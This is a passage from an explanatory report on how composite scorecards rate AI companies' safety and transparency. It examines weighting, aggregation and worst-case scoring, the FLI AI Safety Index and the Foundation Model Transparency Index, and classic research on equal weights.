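A leads, even though developers fixed a much smaller share of its findings. One more evaluation moves a programme 1/50 of the way along the evaluation scale, which adds 0.5 × 1/50 = 0.01 to its score. One more percentage point of findings fixed adds 0.5 × 1/100 = 0.005, half as much. A's 25 extra evaluations are therefore equivalent to 50 percentage points of findings fixed, and B is only 40 points ahead on that measure.

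For any two indicators in an arithmetic mean, the exchange rate is:

(weight of first / range of first) ÷ (weight of second / range of second)

The two-to-one rate in the example was an unintended result of ending the evaluation scale at an arbitrary 50 and using equal weights, which looked neutral. If the evaluation scale runs to 100 instead, one evaluation offsets one percentage point, and B leads by 0.40 to 0.325.

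Changing the weights has a similar effect. If w is the weight on fixing, A scores 0.9 − 0.7w and B scores 0.4 + 0.2w, so B leads when w is above 5/9, or about 0.556. Since A has 25 more evaluations and B is 40 percentage points ahead on fixing, A leads only if one evaluation is worth more than 40/25 = 1.6 percentage points. It is more useful to ask an expert how many percentage points an evaluation is worth than whether the weights should be 50:50 or 40:60, because the expert can think about what an evaluation usually achieves.

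According to the OECD, weights in an arithmetic or geometric mean set the trade-offs between indicators, though designers usually think of them as measures of importance. Most composite indexes use equal weights, which the OECD says can hide the lack of any firm basis for choosing them. Including two indicators that measure nearly the same thing can also give that thing double weight. In an index of how ready businesses are for the internet, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88. The OECD doesn't recommend automatically dropping one of such a pair, because each may capture something the other misses.

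Adeleke and colleagues give 60 per cent of the score to government policy, 30 per cent to background conditions and 10 per cent to civil society. One point on policy therefore offsets six points on civil society. The weights are based on an exercise for the first edition, in which the project's core team divided 100 points among the parts of the index. Civil society has a small share because it influences policy indirectly, but also because the data on it vary more, so the weight only partly reflects its importance.

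How a designer groups indicators also affects their weights. Each of the index's five subject areas counts for a fifth of the score, but labour and skills has three policy indicators, while trust and safety has four. As a result, AI literacy, in the first area, accounts for 4 per cent of a country's score before any penalties, and impact assessments, in the second, for 3 per cent.

The economist Martin Ravallion criticised many development indexes as "mashups", meaning composites whose makers are largely free to choose the components and weights because neither theory nor established practice determines them. He complained, among other things, that the makers pay too little attention to the trade-offs implied by their indexes. GDP is also a weighted sum of very different things, but its weights come from prices, which reflect how much of one thing people will give up to get another. An AI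 safety scorecard can't get its weights this way, because there is no market in which people trade evaluations for repaired flaws.

The OECD holds that the lack of objective weights does not invalidate an index as long as the whole process is transparent. That answers only part of Ravallion's criticism. A designer who publishes two equal weights and a scale of 0 to 50 is fully transparent, but few readers will work out that one evaluation offsets two percentage points of repairs. Publishing the exchange rates themselves would help, at least for the indicators people are most likely to dispute.

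### Limiting compensation

In an arithmetic mean, a high score on one indicator can always make up for a low score on another, at a constant rate. The weighted geometric mean multiplies the scores instead, with the weights as powers:

score = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ

With two equally weighted indicators, the geometric mean is the square root of their product. A scores √(0.9 × 0.2) = 0.42 and B scores √(0.4 × 0.6) = 0.49, so B leads. How much one indicator offsets the other now depends on a programme's scores. One more evaluation raises A's score as much as an increase of about 0.4 percentage points in its fix rate would, because A already runs many evaluations. For B, the equivalent increase is about 3 points. Each programme gains most by improving where it is weak, which the OECD regards as an advantage. However, a zero on either indicator makes the whole score zero.

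In this example there is also a practical reason to multiply. If every evaluation finds ten flaws, A finds 450 and developers fix 90, while B finds 200 and developers fix 120. The number of flaws fixed is proportional to the number of evaluations times the share fixed, so the geometric mean ranks the programmes by flaws fixed. A designer who cares about that number could also count it directly. This reason for multiplying depends on how the two indicators are related, and it would not apply to a mixture of, say, testing and openness.

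Whether a scorecard adds or multiplies its component scores can change a published ranking. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, rate AI models on four risks in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Higher scores mean safer behaviour. The American company xAI scores 59.6 overall and the Chinese company Z.ai scores 59.3, which matches a simple average of the four risks. xAI does much better on cyber offence (71.2 against 61.1) but worse on manipulation (41.4 against 48.1) and loss of control. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them, would put Z.ai ahead by 58.9 to 58.4. Both gaps are too small to mean much, but a league table would still place one company above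 the other.

Adeleke and colleagues also limit compensation, using a penalty. They compute an ordinary weighted average, then reduce it for countries whose governments have used AI systems that pose unacceptable risks to human rights or democracy. They multiply the score by 0.96 for one documented case, 0.93 for two, 0.91 for three and 0.90 for four or more. The penalty affects 35 countries. Because they apply it last and to the whole score, no single good indicator can cancel it.

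A generally strong country can still rank above a weaker one despite the penalty. A country with 60 points and four documented cases ends up with 54, ahead of a country with 53 points and none. Each additional case also adds a smaller penalty than the last, and a fifth adds nothing. Only documented cases count, and cases are more likely to come to light in countries with a free press and good access to official records.

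### Average or worst case

Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can rephrase a request until a model complies. An average score over many phrasings understates that danger, so Emmerson and colleagues let users of their dashboard switch between an average and a worst-case score.

One scorecard uses 1,188 test items from 19 public benchmarks, each altered in several ways intended to keep the harm the same. Four alterations change features such as the wording or framing. Another places the request in a simulated work setting, with documents, earlier messages and some pressure to complete the task. The score excludes results on the original items because models may have seen public tests during training. The average score uses the results on all the altered versions, while the worst-case score takes the lowest result for each item and averages these across items. Across 18 models, switching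 to the worst case lowered scores by 14 to 37 points.

A model's worst-case score will be lower than its average score if its behaviour varies between versions of the same item. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of failing each version of an item, independently of the others, and that there are five versions. Its average score is 90. It passes all five versions of an item with probability 0.9⁵, so its worst-case score is 59. If the model instead fails every version of the same 10 per cent of items, both scores are 90. The gap between the scores therefore measures how much a model's safety depends on phrasing, not how often it fails overall. The gap also depends on how many versions the testers try. With ten versions, the first model's worst-case score would be 35, so worst-case scores from two testers are comparable only if they tried a similar number of versions.

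Scoring each item by its worst result suits deliberate misuse better than averaging does, but it is also more sensitive to errors in the test. If an alteration goes wrong and the model gets a low score on it, that score becomes the item's whole score instead of one part of an average. In a blind check of a sample, a human rater judged that 83 per cent of the altered items still tested the original harm.

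The pipeline also allows compensation between items, because it averages across them. The worst-case rule stops a good answer to one phrasing from making up for a bad answer to another, but a model that fails badly on one group of weapons questions can still recover the points on the rest.

### Testing the result

The OECD recommends recalculating an index with other reasonable choices and reporting how much the scores and ranks move. For the two invented programmes, the results are:

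| Version | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, evaluations from 0 to 50, arithmetic mean | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Same, but with the geometric mean | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Same as first, but with evaluations from 0 to 100 | 0.325 | 0.40 |
| Same as first, but with a weight of 0.6 on fixing | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Same as first, but with the logarithmic scale for evaluations | 0.59 | 0.69 |

B leads in four of the five versions, but that count isn't evidence for B, since anyone could add more versions that favour A. The table shows that the order depends on how the scorecard is designed as well as on the data, so a designer who publishes only the first row has decided the result, perhaps without knowing it.

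Adeleke and colleagues report an independent audit that recalculated their ranking in 47 ways, with different scales, weights and combining rules. Even among the methods closest to their own, about a third of countries moved by more than ten places. Norway stayed first throughout the published range, while South Africa, which ranks 77th, could be anywhere from 48th to 79th. No single indicator mattered much. Leaving out the most influential one, the share of electricity from low-carbon sources, shifted countries by only 34 places in total.

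Using the geometric mean changed the ranks most, although the audit reduced its effect by adding 50 to each score before multiplying and subtracting 50 from the result. With equal weights, a country with 80 on one part and 0 on another would then score 31 instead of zero, compared with 40 from simple averaging. But the published ranges leave out the geometric mean, as well as each country's highest and lowest rank. The ranges are therefore based on adding the scores, and they understate the uncertainty for anyone who doesn't accept that method. Adeleke and colleagues defend adding on the grounds that AI policy is so new that many countries still have zeros, which multiplying would penalise heavily.

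Emmerson and colleagues leave some of this testing to the reader. Besides the worst-case switch, their dashboard has a slider for how much a model's general capability should count against it. If s is the safety score and c the capability score, both out of 100, the result is a weighted geometric mean:

score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

Suppose one model has a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 50, and another has 70 and 20. When w is 0, only behaviour counts, and the first model leads by 80 to 70. When w is 0.5, the second leads by 75 to 63 because it could do less damage if it misbehaved. When w is 1, behaviour doesn't count. Moving the slider changes the concept being measured as well as the weight, from how readily a model does harm to how much harm it is capable of, which takes the designer back to the first of the OECD's steps.

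People seem more confident that they know what such a score means than what it leaves out. Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore the dashboard and then rate their own understanding. Twenty rated their understanding of what the score meant at least four out of five, but only ten rated their understanding of what it did not represent that highly.

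## How are AI companies' safety practices scored today?

The scorecards described so far use a formula to turn data into a score. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts instead read a file of evidence on nine AI companies and gave them letter grades. The institute is a US non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. It publishes the index twice a year, and the Summer 2026 edition, from July, is the fourth.

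### Grades from a panel

The institute's staff chose 37 indicators and sorted them into six domains:

| Domain | Indicators | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, by the company and by outsiders |
| Current harms | 9 | Results on public safety tests, privacy, watermarks, incidents, military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | The company's published policy for managing severe risks |
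| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure and protection of whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | 10 | Openness about models, voluntary commitments, incident reports, stance on regulation |

Thirty-five of the indicators come from the Winter 2025 edition. The two new ones, on major safety incidents and military use, are in the current harms category.

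To choose the companies, the staff consulted a public leaderboard of AI models as of 11 April 2026, considered which companies were still investing in advanced models, and included at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. They then gathered evidence up to 3 June from company documents, research papers, test results and news reports, and sent each company a 35-question survey. The grading sheets also explain the relevant Chinese, European and American rules. Without that background, a reviewer might mistake a Chinese company's lack of voluntary pledges for a lack of any obligations.

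The seven reviewers graded only the domains within their expertise, so not all of them graded all six domains. Each grade has a numerical value, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. The institute averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores with equal weight. Within a domain, each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator. The grading scales describe absolute standards, so adding a tenth company should not change the scores of the other nine, as it can with min-max scaling.

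The reviewers use their own judgement to do the normalising and weighting that other indexes do by formula. This has an advantage, because an expert can notice that an impressive policy has no force. For example, OpenAI would get full marks on a yes/no question about whether it has a Safety Advisory Group, but the reviewers noted that OpenAI's leadership can override the group.

The disadvantage is that outsiders can't see how the reviewers arrived at a grade. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so a reader can't tell whether a C means three reviewers all chose C or chose B, C and D. Comparisons between domains are also uncertain, because a domain that happened to get stricter reviewers would have lower grades for every company. Existential safety has the lowest grades of the six domains, and there the written comments suggest that the reviewers did think the companies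 were doing badly. One called even Anthropic's plans "sensible but entirely inadequate".

### The grades and how they changed

| Company | Summer 2026 | Winter 2025 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
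| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | not graded | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Only Meta's overall grade has improved since the winter, and the company rose from sixth place to fourth. Overall grades fell for OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek, and xAI dropped from fourth place to seventh.

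The published scores fit a rule that gives each company the highest letter grade whose value it reaches. OpenAI's 2.28 is just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+, so its lower grade may mean very little. The index itself calls the score a C+ in one place in the text and a C in the table. If the same rule applied in the winter, xAI and DeepSeek scored at least 1.0 then and have since lost at least 0.35 and 0.53 points respectively, more than rounding would explain.

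A large change in score may not reflect an equally large change in practice. xAI did not return the survey this time, after taking part in the previous editions, so reviewers had less evidence about it. It also received an F for current harms, the domain with the two new indicators, where reviewers cited reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of minors. Meta's rise more clearly reflects changes in practice, because the company published a more detailed safety framework and ran more tests, both internally and with outside evaluators.

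The reviewers' comments are often more informative than the grades, because a company that wants to improve can act on a specific finding but can't tell from a D+ where to start. According to the index, no company had tested its flagship model in a human uplift trial, which measures how much a model increases people's ability to cause harm. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished testing its model only after it had been widely used inside the company. The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development unilaterally if their models became too dangerous, and that some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

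### Points for signing and answering

Five of the ten information-sharing indicators record whether a company took a particular voluntary step: reporting to a G7 scheme on AI, signing the European Union's code of practice, signing the safety commitments from the 2024 summit in Seoul, answering the institute's own survey, or endorsing an open letter on superintelligence. These are activity counts inside a composite index, and like other activity counts, they can record a commitment without showing whether it was kept. Mistral and Z.ai both signed the Seoul commitments, under which companies agreed to publish a safety framework, but neither has published one. The grading sheets include this information, so an attentive reviewer could discount the signatures.

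The survey indicator looks self-serving, since answering a questionnaire doesn't make a model any safer, but the institute can reply that the answers disclose facts that were not public, such as how a company handles internal complaints. The indicator also has little direct effect on the total score. If a reviewer weighted the ten indicators equally, this one would make up a tenth of a sixth of the total, worth at most 4.3/60, or 0.07 points. Only one gap between neighbours in the ranking is smaller than that, the 0.01 points between Z.ai, which answered, and Alibaba Cloud, which did not.

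The indirect effect is probably larger, because survey answers also count as evidence in other domains. The five companies that answered (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) hold the top five places. This may be because companies with better practices are more willing to answer, or because answering earns credit for practices that the other companies also have, and the grades can't be used to tell which.

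The superintelligence indicator has a different problem. The open letter, from October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Signing it expresses a view on policy. A company could test its models carefully and still think a ban unworkable, or sign without changing its practices. A few current employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed, but none of those companies' leaders had. The only chief executive to sign was Peng Zhang of Z.ai, which the reviewers gave an F for existential safety.

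A related indicator covers companies' engagement with AI safety laws. Reviewers credited Anthropic with a generally positive approach and criticised OpenAI for opposing a Californian bill, SB 53. Someone who thinks those laws are bad could fairly say that this part of the grade measures agreement with the reviewers. But lobbying against safety rules that would apply to everyone may do more harm than a gap in one company's own testing, so an index that ignored it would be incomplete.

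Grouping indicators into domains also affects their weights. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing. If the indicators within the domain are weighted equally, these three make up an eighth of the overall score, slightly more than seven of the ten information-sharing indicators combined. That weight is defensible, because employees are often the only people who could reveal that a company is ignoring its own policy. But it results from how the designers grouped the indicators, and a reader who sees only the word "governance" is unlikely to guess it.

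### When a company says nothing

The institute acknowledges that it is hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice in its index, because companies control most of what outsiders can know. Its staff can't verify companies' claims and have to assume that official reports are truthful. They don't grade how well companies protect their models from theft, because companies rarely disclose this, and they say the method may undervalue things that are hard to document, such as safety culture. The institute also expects the domain of current harms to understate real harm. Four of the domain's nine indicators are sets of public tests, and the institute suggests treating their results as a minimum.

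Reviewers treated missing evidence differently. On governance, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at those companies. Mushkani reports a separate score for each treatment, whereas a panel average combines them in proportions that depend on which reviewers graded the domain.

Mistral, the French company in last place, said the framework was not suited to its approach to developing AI, according to an Agence France-Presse report carried by NDTV. Mistral makes open models, which users can download and modify, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind keep theirs closed. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said his organisation had contacted Mistral many times but the company had not answered the survey.

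The objection has some merit, because a developer whose model runs on other people's computers can't monitor its use or withdraw it. Indicators that reward control over a model after release will therefore favour closed companies. But this loss of control is arguably a risk that a safety index ought to count. Openness also doesn't explain why Mistral came last, since Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud make open models too and both scored more than twice as much. The reviewers mainly criticised Mistral for publishing no safety framework, doing poorly on safety tests and playing down severe risks, and it could address all three without closing its models.

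### A hundred yes/no questions

Researchers at Stanford and other American universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which covers only what developers disclose about their flagship models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes/no indicators. Thirty-four concern the resources used to build a model, such as training data, computing power and labour. Thirty concern the model itself, including its capabilities and risks, and 36 concern how people use it and what the company does about misuse.

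Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed in 89.4 per cent of the 1,300 cases. They settled the other 138 by discussion. Each company then saw its provisional score and could clarify or add to its disclosures, which raised scores by 9.7 points on average. Companies that did not respond did not get this increase.

Seven of the companies had prepared their own reports for the index, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public sources. The first group averaged about 54 points and the second about 25. Part of the gap reflects a real difference in openness, because the first group also averaged more points (4.6 against 3.5) on six indicators for which the evidence has to be public anyway, such as whether the model can be downloaded. But that difference is proportionally much smaller, so much of the overall gap probably comes from information that companies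 revealed only because they took part. Answering the Future of Life Institute's survey may raise companies' scores in the same way.

IBM came first with 95 points, the highest score in the transparency index's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. None of these three is in the AI Safety Index. Eight companies appear in both indexes, which rank them in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.79 (1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relation). Both indexes reward disclosure, which weakens this agreement as confirmation. DeepSeek's position differs most, at fourth of the eight for transparency and seventh for safety. It discloses a good deal about its model and how it built it, but has not published a safety framework.

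Like other counts, the score is easy to check, but companies earn points only for disclosure. A company that tests its model for risks and publishes the results gets the same point whether the results are good or bad. The index can be useful for showing whether outsiders can judge a company's safety, but a score of 95 doesn't mean that a model is safe.

### Did transparency collapse in 2025?

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Several other things changed at the same time, so the fall may not mean that most of the progress made in 2024 was lost.

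The average score fell 17 points between the 2024 and 2025 editions, and about half of that fall came from a change in the list of companies. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were added in 2025 and averaged about 22 points. Without them, the 2025 average would have been 49.

Nine companies appear in both editions. Seven of them fell and two rose. AI21 Labs fell slightly, and the other eight went from an average of 53 to 47:

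| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | -2 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | -5 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | -6 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | -14 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | -29 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | -37 |

Mistral accounts for most of the drop in that average. In 2024 it prepared its own report about an open model. In 2025 it prepared no report, and its flagship model was closed. The other seven companies in the table fell by little more than one point on average, because gains at IBM and Writer (47 points together) nearly offset the losses at the other five (56 points).

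The indicators also changed. Of the 100 used in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were altered and 9 stayed the same. Wan and colleagues deliberately made some of them stricter because earlier editions had given points for useless statements, such as that a language model is capable of "text generation". To earn the point for capabilities in 2025, a company had to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. Other changes made points easier to get. Companies now have to name only their five largest data sources of each type, and a company that lacks a figure can earn the point by naming the supplier that has it. The stricter rules probably outweighed the easier ones, but nobody has checked by rescoring the 2024 disclosures under the 2025 rules.

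The best evidence of a real decline therefore comes from comparing what the same company disclosed on the same point in both years. AI21 Labs said in 2024 that its training data contained 1.2 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), but gave no figure in 2025. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 and named no supplier in 2025. Meta stopped disclosing how many chips it used for training, although it still gave their type and the total hours. These companies became less open on these points, but how much transparency fell overall is unknown, and the drop from 58 to 41 is a poor estimate of it.

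### Does the index reward paperwork?

The strongest criticism of the index came soon after its first edition. In *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (2023), four researchers writing for EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, argued that the index measured how well a company had documented a commercial product. They disclosed an interest, since all of them had worked on BLOOM-Z, an open model that the index scored, or belonged to institutions that had. They thought BLOOM-Z deserved a score of 85 per cent.

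They mainly objected that a company could earn many of the points by writing documents, whether or not those documents were of any value. They thought companies would game the index by hiring people to write something about each item. In their view, a company does not become more transparent by writing about the harm its model might do, just as a gun maker does not become more transparent by handing out leaflets about firearm injuries. They also expected the index to favour large companies, since small research groups can't spare people for this work.

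They were particularly unhappy with how little credit the index gave for releasing a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and its training data. Researchers with access to both can check a developer's claims for themselves. By EleutherAI's count, the two were worth 3 points out of 100. GPT-4 scored 48, although OpenAI had revealed almost nothing technical about it.

The index's designers replied that a developer who releases weights earns points on six indicators, including those for keeping a change log and for having a policy on retiring old versions. EleutherAI answered that GPT-4 had earned five of those six without releasing its weights. EleutherAI had the stronger argument, because a company deciding whether to release its weights cares about how many points the release would add, and it would have added only one. The 2025 edition still has a single indicator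 for open weights, although other indicators give points for access to code and data.

EleutherAI and the index's designers also disagreed about questions on user data, which make little sense for a research model that collects none. The designers said they would give the points to any developer who stated that it did not store or sell such data. EleutherAI thought it unreasonable to expect researchers to deny in advance every accusation someone might make against them. This is a fair complaint about how the index treats research projects, but it matters less for companies with millions of users.

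Later editions dealt with several of EleutherAI's criticisms. The stricter 2025 indicators make it harder to earn points with vague text. Developers who rent computing power no longer lose points for energy figures that only the supplier has. EleutherAI had also complained that readers couldn't see how much scores changed after companies commented on them, and the 2025 edition reports this.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the index in 2025, well behind the start-ups Writer and AI21 Labs. The prediction that large companies would win has so far been mostly wrong. A company's willingness to spend time on the index seems to matter more than its size. One company that declined to take part said that its team was too busy to write a report.

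Developers of open models averaged about 50 points in 2025, against about 35 for developers of closed models, even though the index gives few points for openness itself. IBM and AI21 Labs account for this lead. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, whose open models are much better known, averaged about 30. Whether their low scores are a fault in the index depends on who is reading it. A researcher can learn a lot from a model that anyone can download, even if its developer explains little, but a regulator can't tell from the weights where the training data came from.

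The 2024 results are the best reply to the charge of paperwork. That year the designers asked companies to submit reports, and each company disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. These disclosures account for much of the rise in the average score from 37 to 58. Several companies revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used for training. Some of the other new information was closer to what EleutherAI had predicted, such as statements by companies that they did not use human labour to create training data. Some gains did not last. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but left out all three in 2025.

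### Narrower scorecards

Some scorecards cover a single type of evidence. SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, rates companies' published safety frameworks and last updated its ratings in July 2026. It assesses whether a company identifies risks systematically, sets measurable thresholds for how much risk it will tolerate, has measures to reduce risks, and makes somebody responsible for them. This is a good way to find weak or missing promises, but it doesn't measure whether companies follow their frameworks.

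Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that companies had kept the voluntary commitments they made to the Biden White House. The evidence was thinnest for the promise to protect model weights from theft. They found that 11 of the 16 companies had published nothing about this by the end of 2024. A year later, 8 of the 13 companies in the transparency index disclosed how they protect their weights, partly because some of them did so for the index. The two groups of companies differ, so the proportions are not strictly comparable. Still, this is some evidence that being scored can get a company to disclose information that a promise alone did not, though it doesn't show that the protection works.

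AI Lab Watch is the work of one person, Zach Stein-Perlman, who assessed what leading companies were doing to avert catastrophic risks. He also ran AISafetyClaims.org, a site about the safety claims companies make. The Future of Life Institute counts both among the most comprehensive efforts of their kind.

These scorecards are not fully independent of each other. The AI Safety Index uses SaferAI's indicators for its domain on safety frameworks and draws on SaferAI's evidence, though its own reviewers do the grading. For existential safety, it relies partly on AI Lab Watch's list of companies' safety research. If SaferAI overlooked a document, the omission could affect both its own ratings and the Index's grades, and agreement between the two could give readers unwarranted confidence.

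Keeping a scorecard up to date is also a lot of work. When the institute published its index in July 2026, AI Lab Watch had gone ten months without an update. The transparency index took its team a year. To see whether software could help, the team had an AI agent search for information on the six companies that had not submitted reports. On average, the agent found material the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company and missed material they had found on 8. It also returned some results that only looked relevant, so people still had to check everything it found.

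## When do the weights change the result?

In the earlier comparison of two invented programmes, raising one weight from 0.5 to 0.6 reversed their order. But psychologists who studied prediction in the 1970s found that the choice of weights often made little difference, and their reasons help to identify the scorecards for which it does.

### The case for equal weights

Suppose a university wants to use grades and test scores to predict how well its applicants will do. If it has records of past students, it can use regression to find the weights that best fit their results. It can also put the grades and scores on a common scale and add them up. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared both methods with predictions by people who had much the same information. The figures below are correlations between predictions and outcomes, so 1 would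 be perfect and 0 useless. The regression figures are for cases that were not used to set the weights.

| Outcome to predict | People | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis in 861 psychiatric patients | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades of 90 Illinois students, predicted by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, predicted by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
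| Later faculty ratings of 111 Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The two middle rows use the same grades and indicators, so the table has only three separate comparisons of equal weights with regression. Equal weights predicted better in two of them, and regression did better in the one with the most data, which had 78 patients for each of the 11 test scores. The Illinois study had only nine students per indicator. Dawes's rule of thumb is that regression needs as many as 15 or 20 cases per indicator before its weights predict better than equal ones.

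By that rule, nobody could fit weights for a rating of AI companies. Fitting them to the six domains of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index would require at least 90 companies, and fitting them to its 37 indicators would require 555. The index covers nine. There is also no measure of safety to fit the weights to. Dawes thought equal weights were still reasonable in such cases. His example was admitting students for their long-term professional success, which nobody could define well or measure until at least 20 years later.

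He argued that experts are good at choosing which indicators to look at and poor at combining them. He and a colleague wrote that the trick is to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add". They also tried weights that were random except that each indicator counted in the right direction, and even these predicted better on average than the people in all four rows.

Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, explained the mathematics. Take uncorrelated indicators, standardised as z-scores. Using the wrong weight for one of them then costs

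loss = (best weight − weight used)²

as a share of the variation in the outcome. If the best weight is 0.9 and the designer uses 0.8, the loss is only 1 per cent. Now let each best weight lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75, with equal probability, and use 0.5 for all of them. The average loss is 0.5²/12, or 1/48, per indicator. With three indicators, the best weights would explain about 81 per cent of the variation on average and equal weights about 75 per cent. (Wainer gives the loss as 1/96 per indicator, apparently because of a slip in the integration, but his conclusion survives the correction.)

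The result depends on the best weights being fairly similar. With two indicators whose best weights are 0.9 and 0.1, equal weights reduce the explained variation from 82 to 50 per cent. If protecting a model from theft mattered far more than anything else a company did, a scorecard that gave it the same weight as a watermarking policy would be a poor guide.

### Three conditions

Equal weights also require the designer to know whether a higher value of each indicator is better or worse. Wainer advises discarding any indicator whose direction is unclear. Incident counts would fail that test because better reporting raises them, and no choice of weight can correct an indicator that counts in the wrong direction.

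The scales must also be comparable. Dawes describes one applicant with a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and another with 680 and 3.7. Adding the raw numbers gives 753.3 and 683.7, so the grades barely affect the total. Serious applicants' test scores ran from 500 to 800 and their grades from 3.0 to 4.0. Rescaling both ranges to run from 0 to 1 gives the first applicant 0.83 and 0.30, and the second 0.60 and 0.70. The second applicant then has the higher average, 0.65 to 0.57.

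Finally, the indicators should correlate positively. Suppose one designer computes X + 2Y and another computes 2X + Y from the same standardised indicators. If X and Y are uncorrelated, the two indexes have a correlation of 0.80, as Dawes notes. The general formula is (4 + 5r)/(5 + 4r), where r is the correlation between X and Y. When r is 0.9, the indexes have a correlation of 0.99, so the choice of weights makes little difference. When r is −0.8, the correlation is zero, so the same data produce two unrelated rankings. The indicators for the invented programmes at the start also moved in opposite directions, since the programme that ran more evaluations had fewer of its findings fixed.

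### Stated weight and actual influence

An indicator's influence on the ranking depends on how much it varies as well as on its weight. Suppose that two uncorrelated indicators each have a weight of 0.5, and that companies' scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 on the first and 0.1 on the second. Each indicator contributes its squared weight times its squared standard deviation to the variance of the total:

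first: 0.5² × 0.3² = 0.0225

second: 0.5² × 0.1² = 0.0025

The first indicator accounts for 90 per cent of the variance in the composite score and the second for 10 per cent, so the first largely determines the ranking even though the two have equal weights. Weights of 0.25 for the first and 0.75 for the second would give them equal influence.

An indicator's influence on the index also depends on its correlations with the other indicators. In *Ratings and rankings*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) define this influence as the share by which the variance of the index would fall, on average, if that indicator were held fixed. When the relationship is linear, this is the squared correlation between the indicator and the index. In their example, a dean rates staff on publications, teaching and administration, with equal weights and equal spread. If teaching and administration have a correlation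 of 0.7 and neither is correlated with publications, each of the two has an influence of 0.66, while publications have only 0.23. A researcher could reasonably complain that the equal weights favour teaching.

Real indexes show the same effect. In the 2009 edition of the United Nations' Human Development Index, income had a weight of a third and school enrolment a ninth, but Paruolo and colleagues found that their influence was nearly equal, at 0.84 and 0.81. The index's four indicators were so closely correlated that the weights were "little more than cosmetic". Negative correlations had the opposite effect in the Sustainable Society Index, where two components had the same weight but one had an influence of about two thirds and the other a tenth or less.

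A designer can't always correct this by changing the weights. In four of the five indexes for which Paruolo and colleagues tried to do so, no set of positive weights would have produced the influence that the stated weights implied. *Weights and importance in composite indicators* (Becker, Saisana and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from the Resource Governance Index, which rates how openly 58 countries manage oil, gas and mining. Its designers considered reporting practices twice as important as each of the other three components and gave them a weight of 0.4, but reporting's share of the total influence was 0.30. Raising that share to 0.4 and giving each of the others 0.2 would have required a weight of 1.30 on reporting and −0.46 on safeguards and quality controls, so a country would have lost points for having better safeguards.

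The Good Country Index, which is meant to rate what countries contribute to the rest of the world, has seven components with equal weights. International peace and security should therefore have a seventh of the influence, but Becker and colleagues found that it had less than 2 per cent, because countries that did well on it tended to do worse on the others. When they adjusted the weights to even out the influence, Sudan rose 86 places in the ranking of 125 countries and South Africa fell 67.

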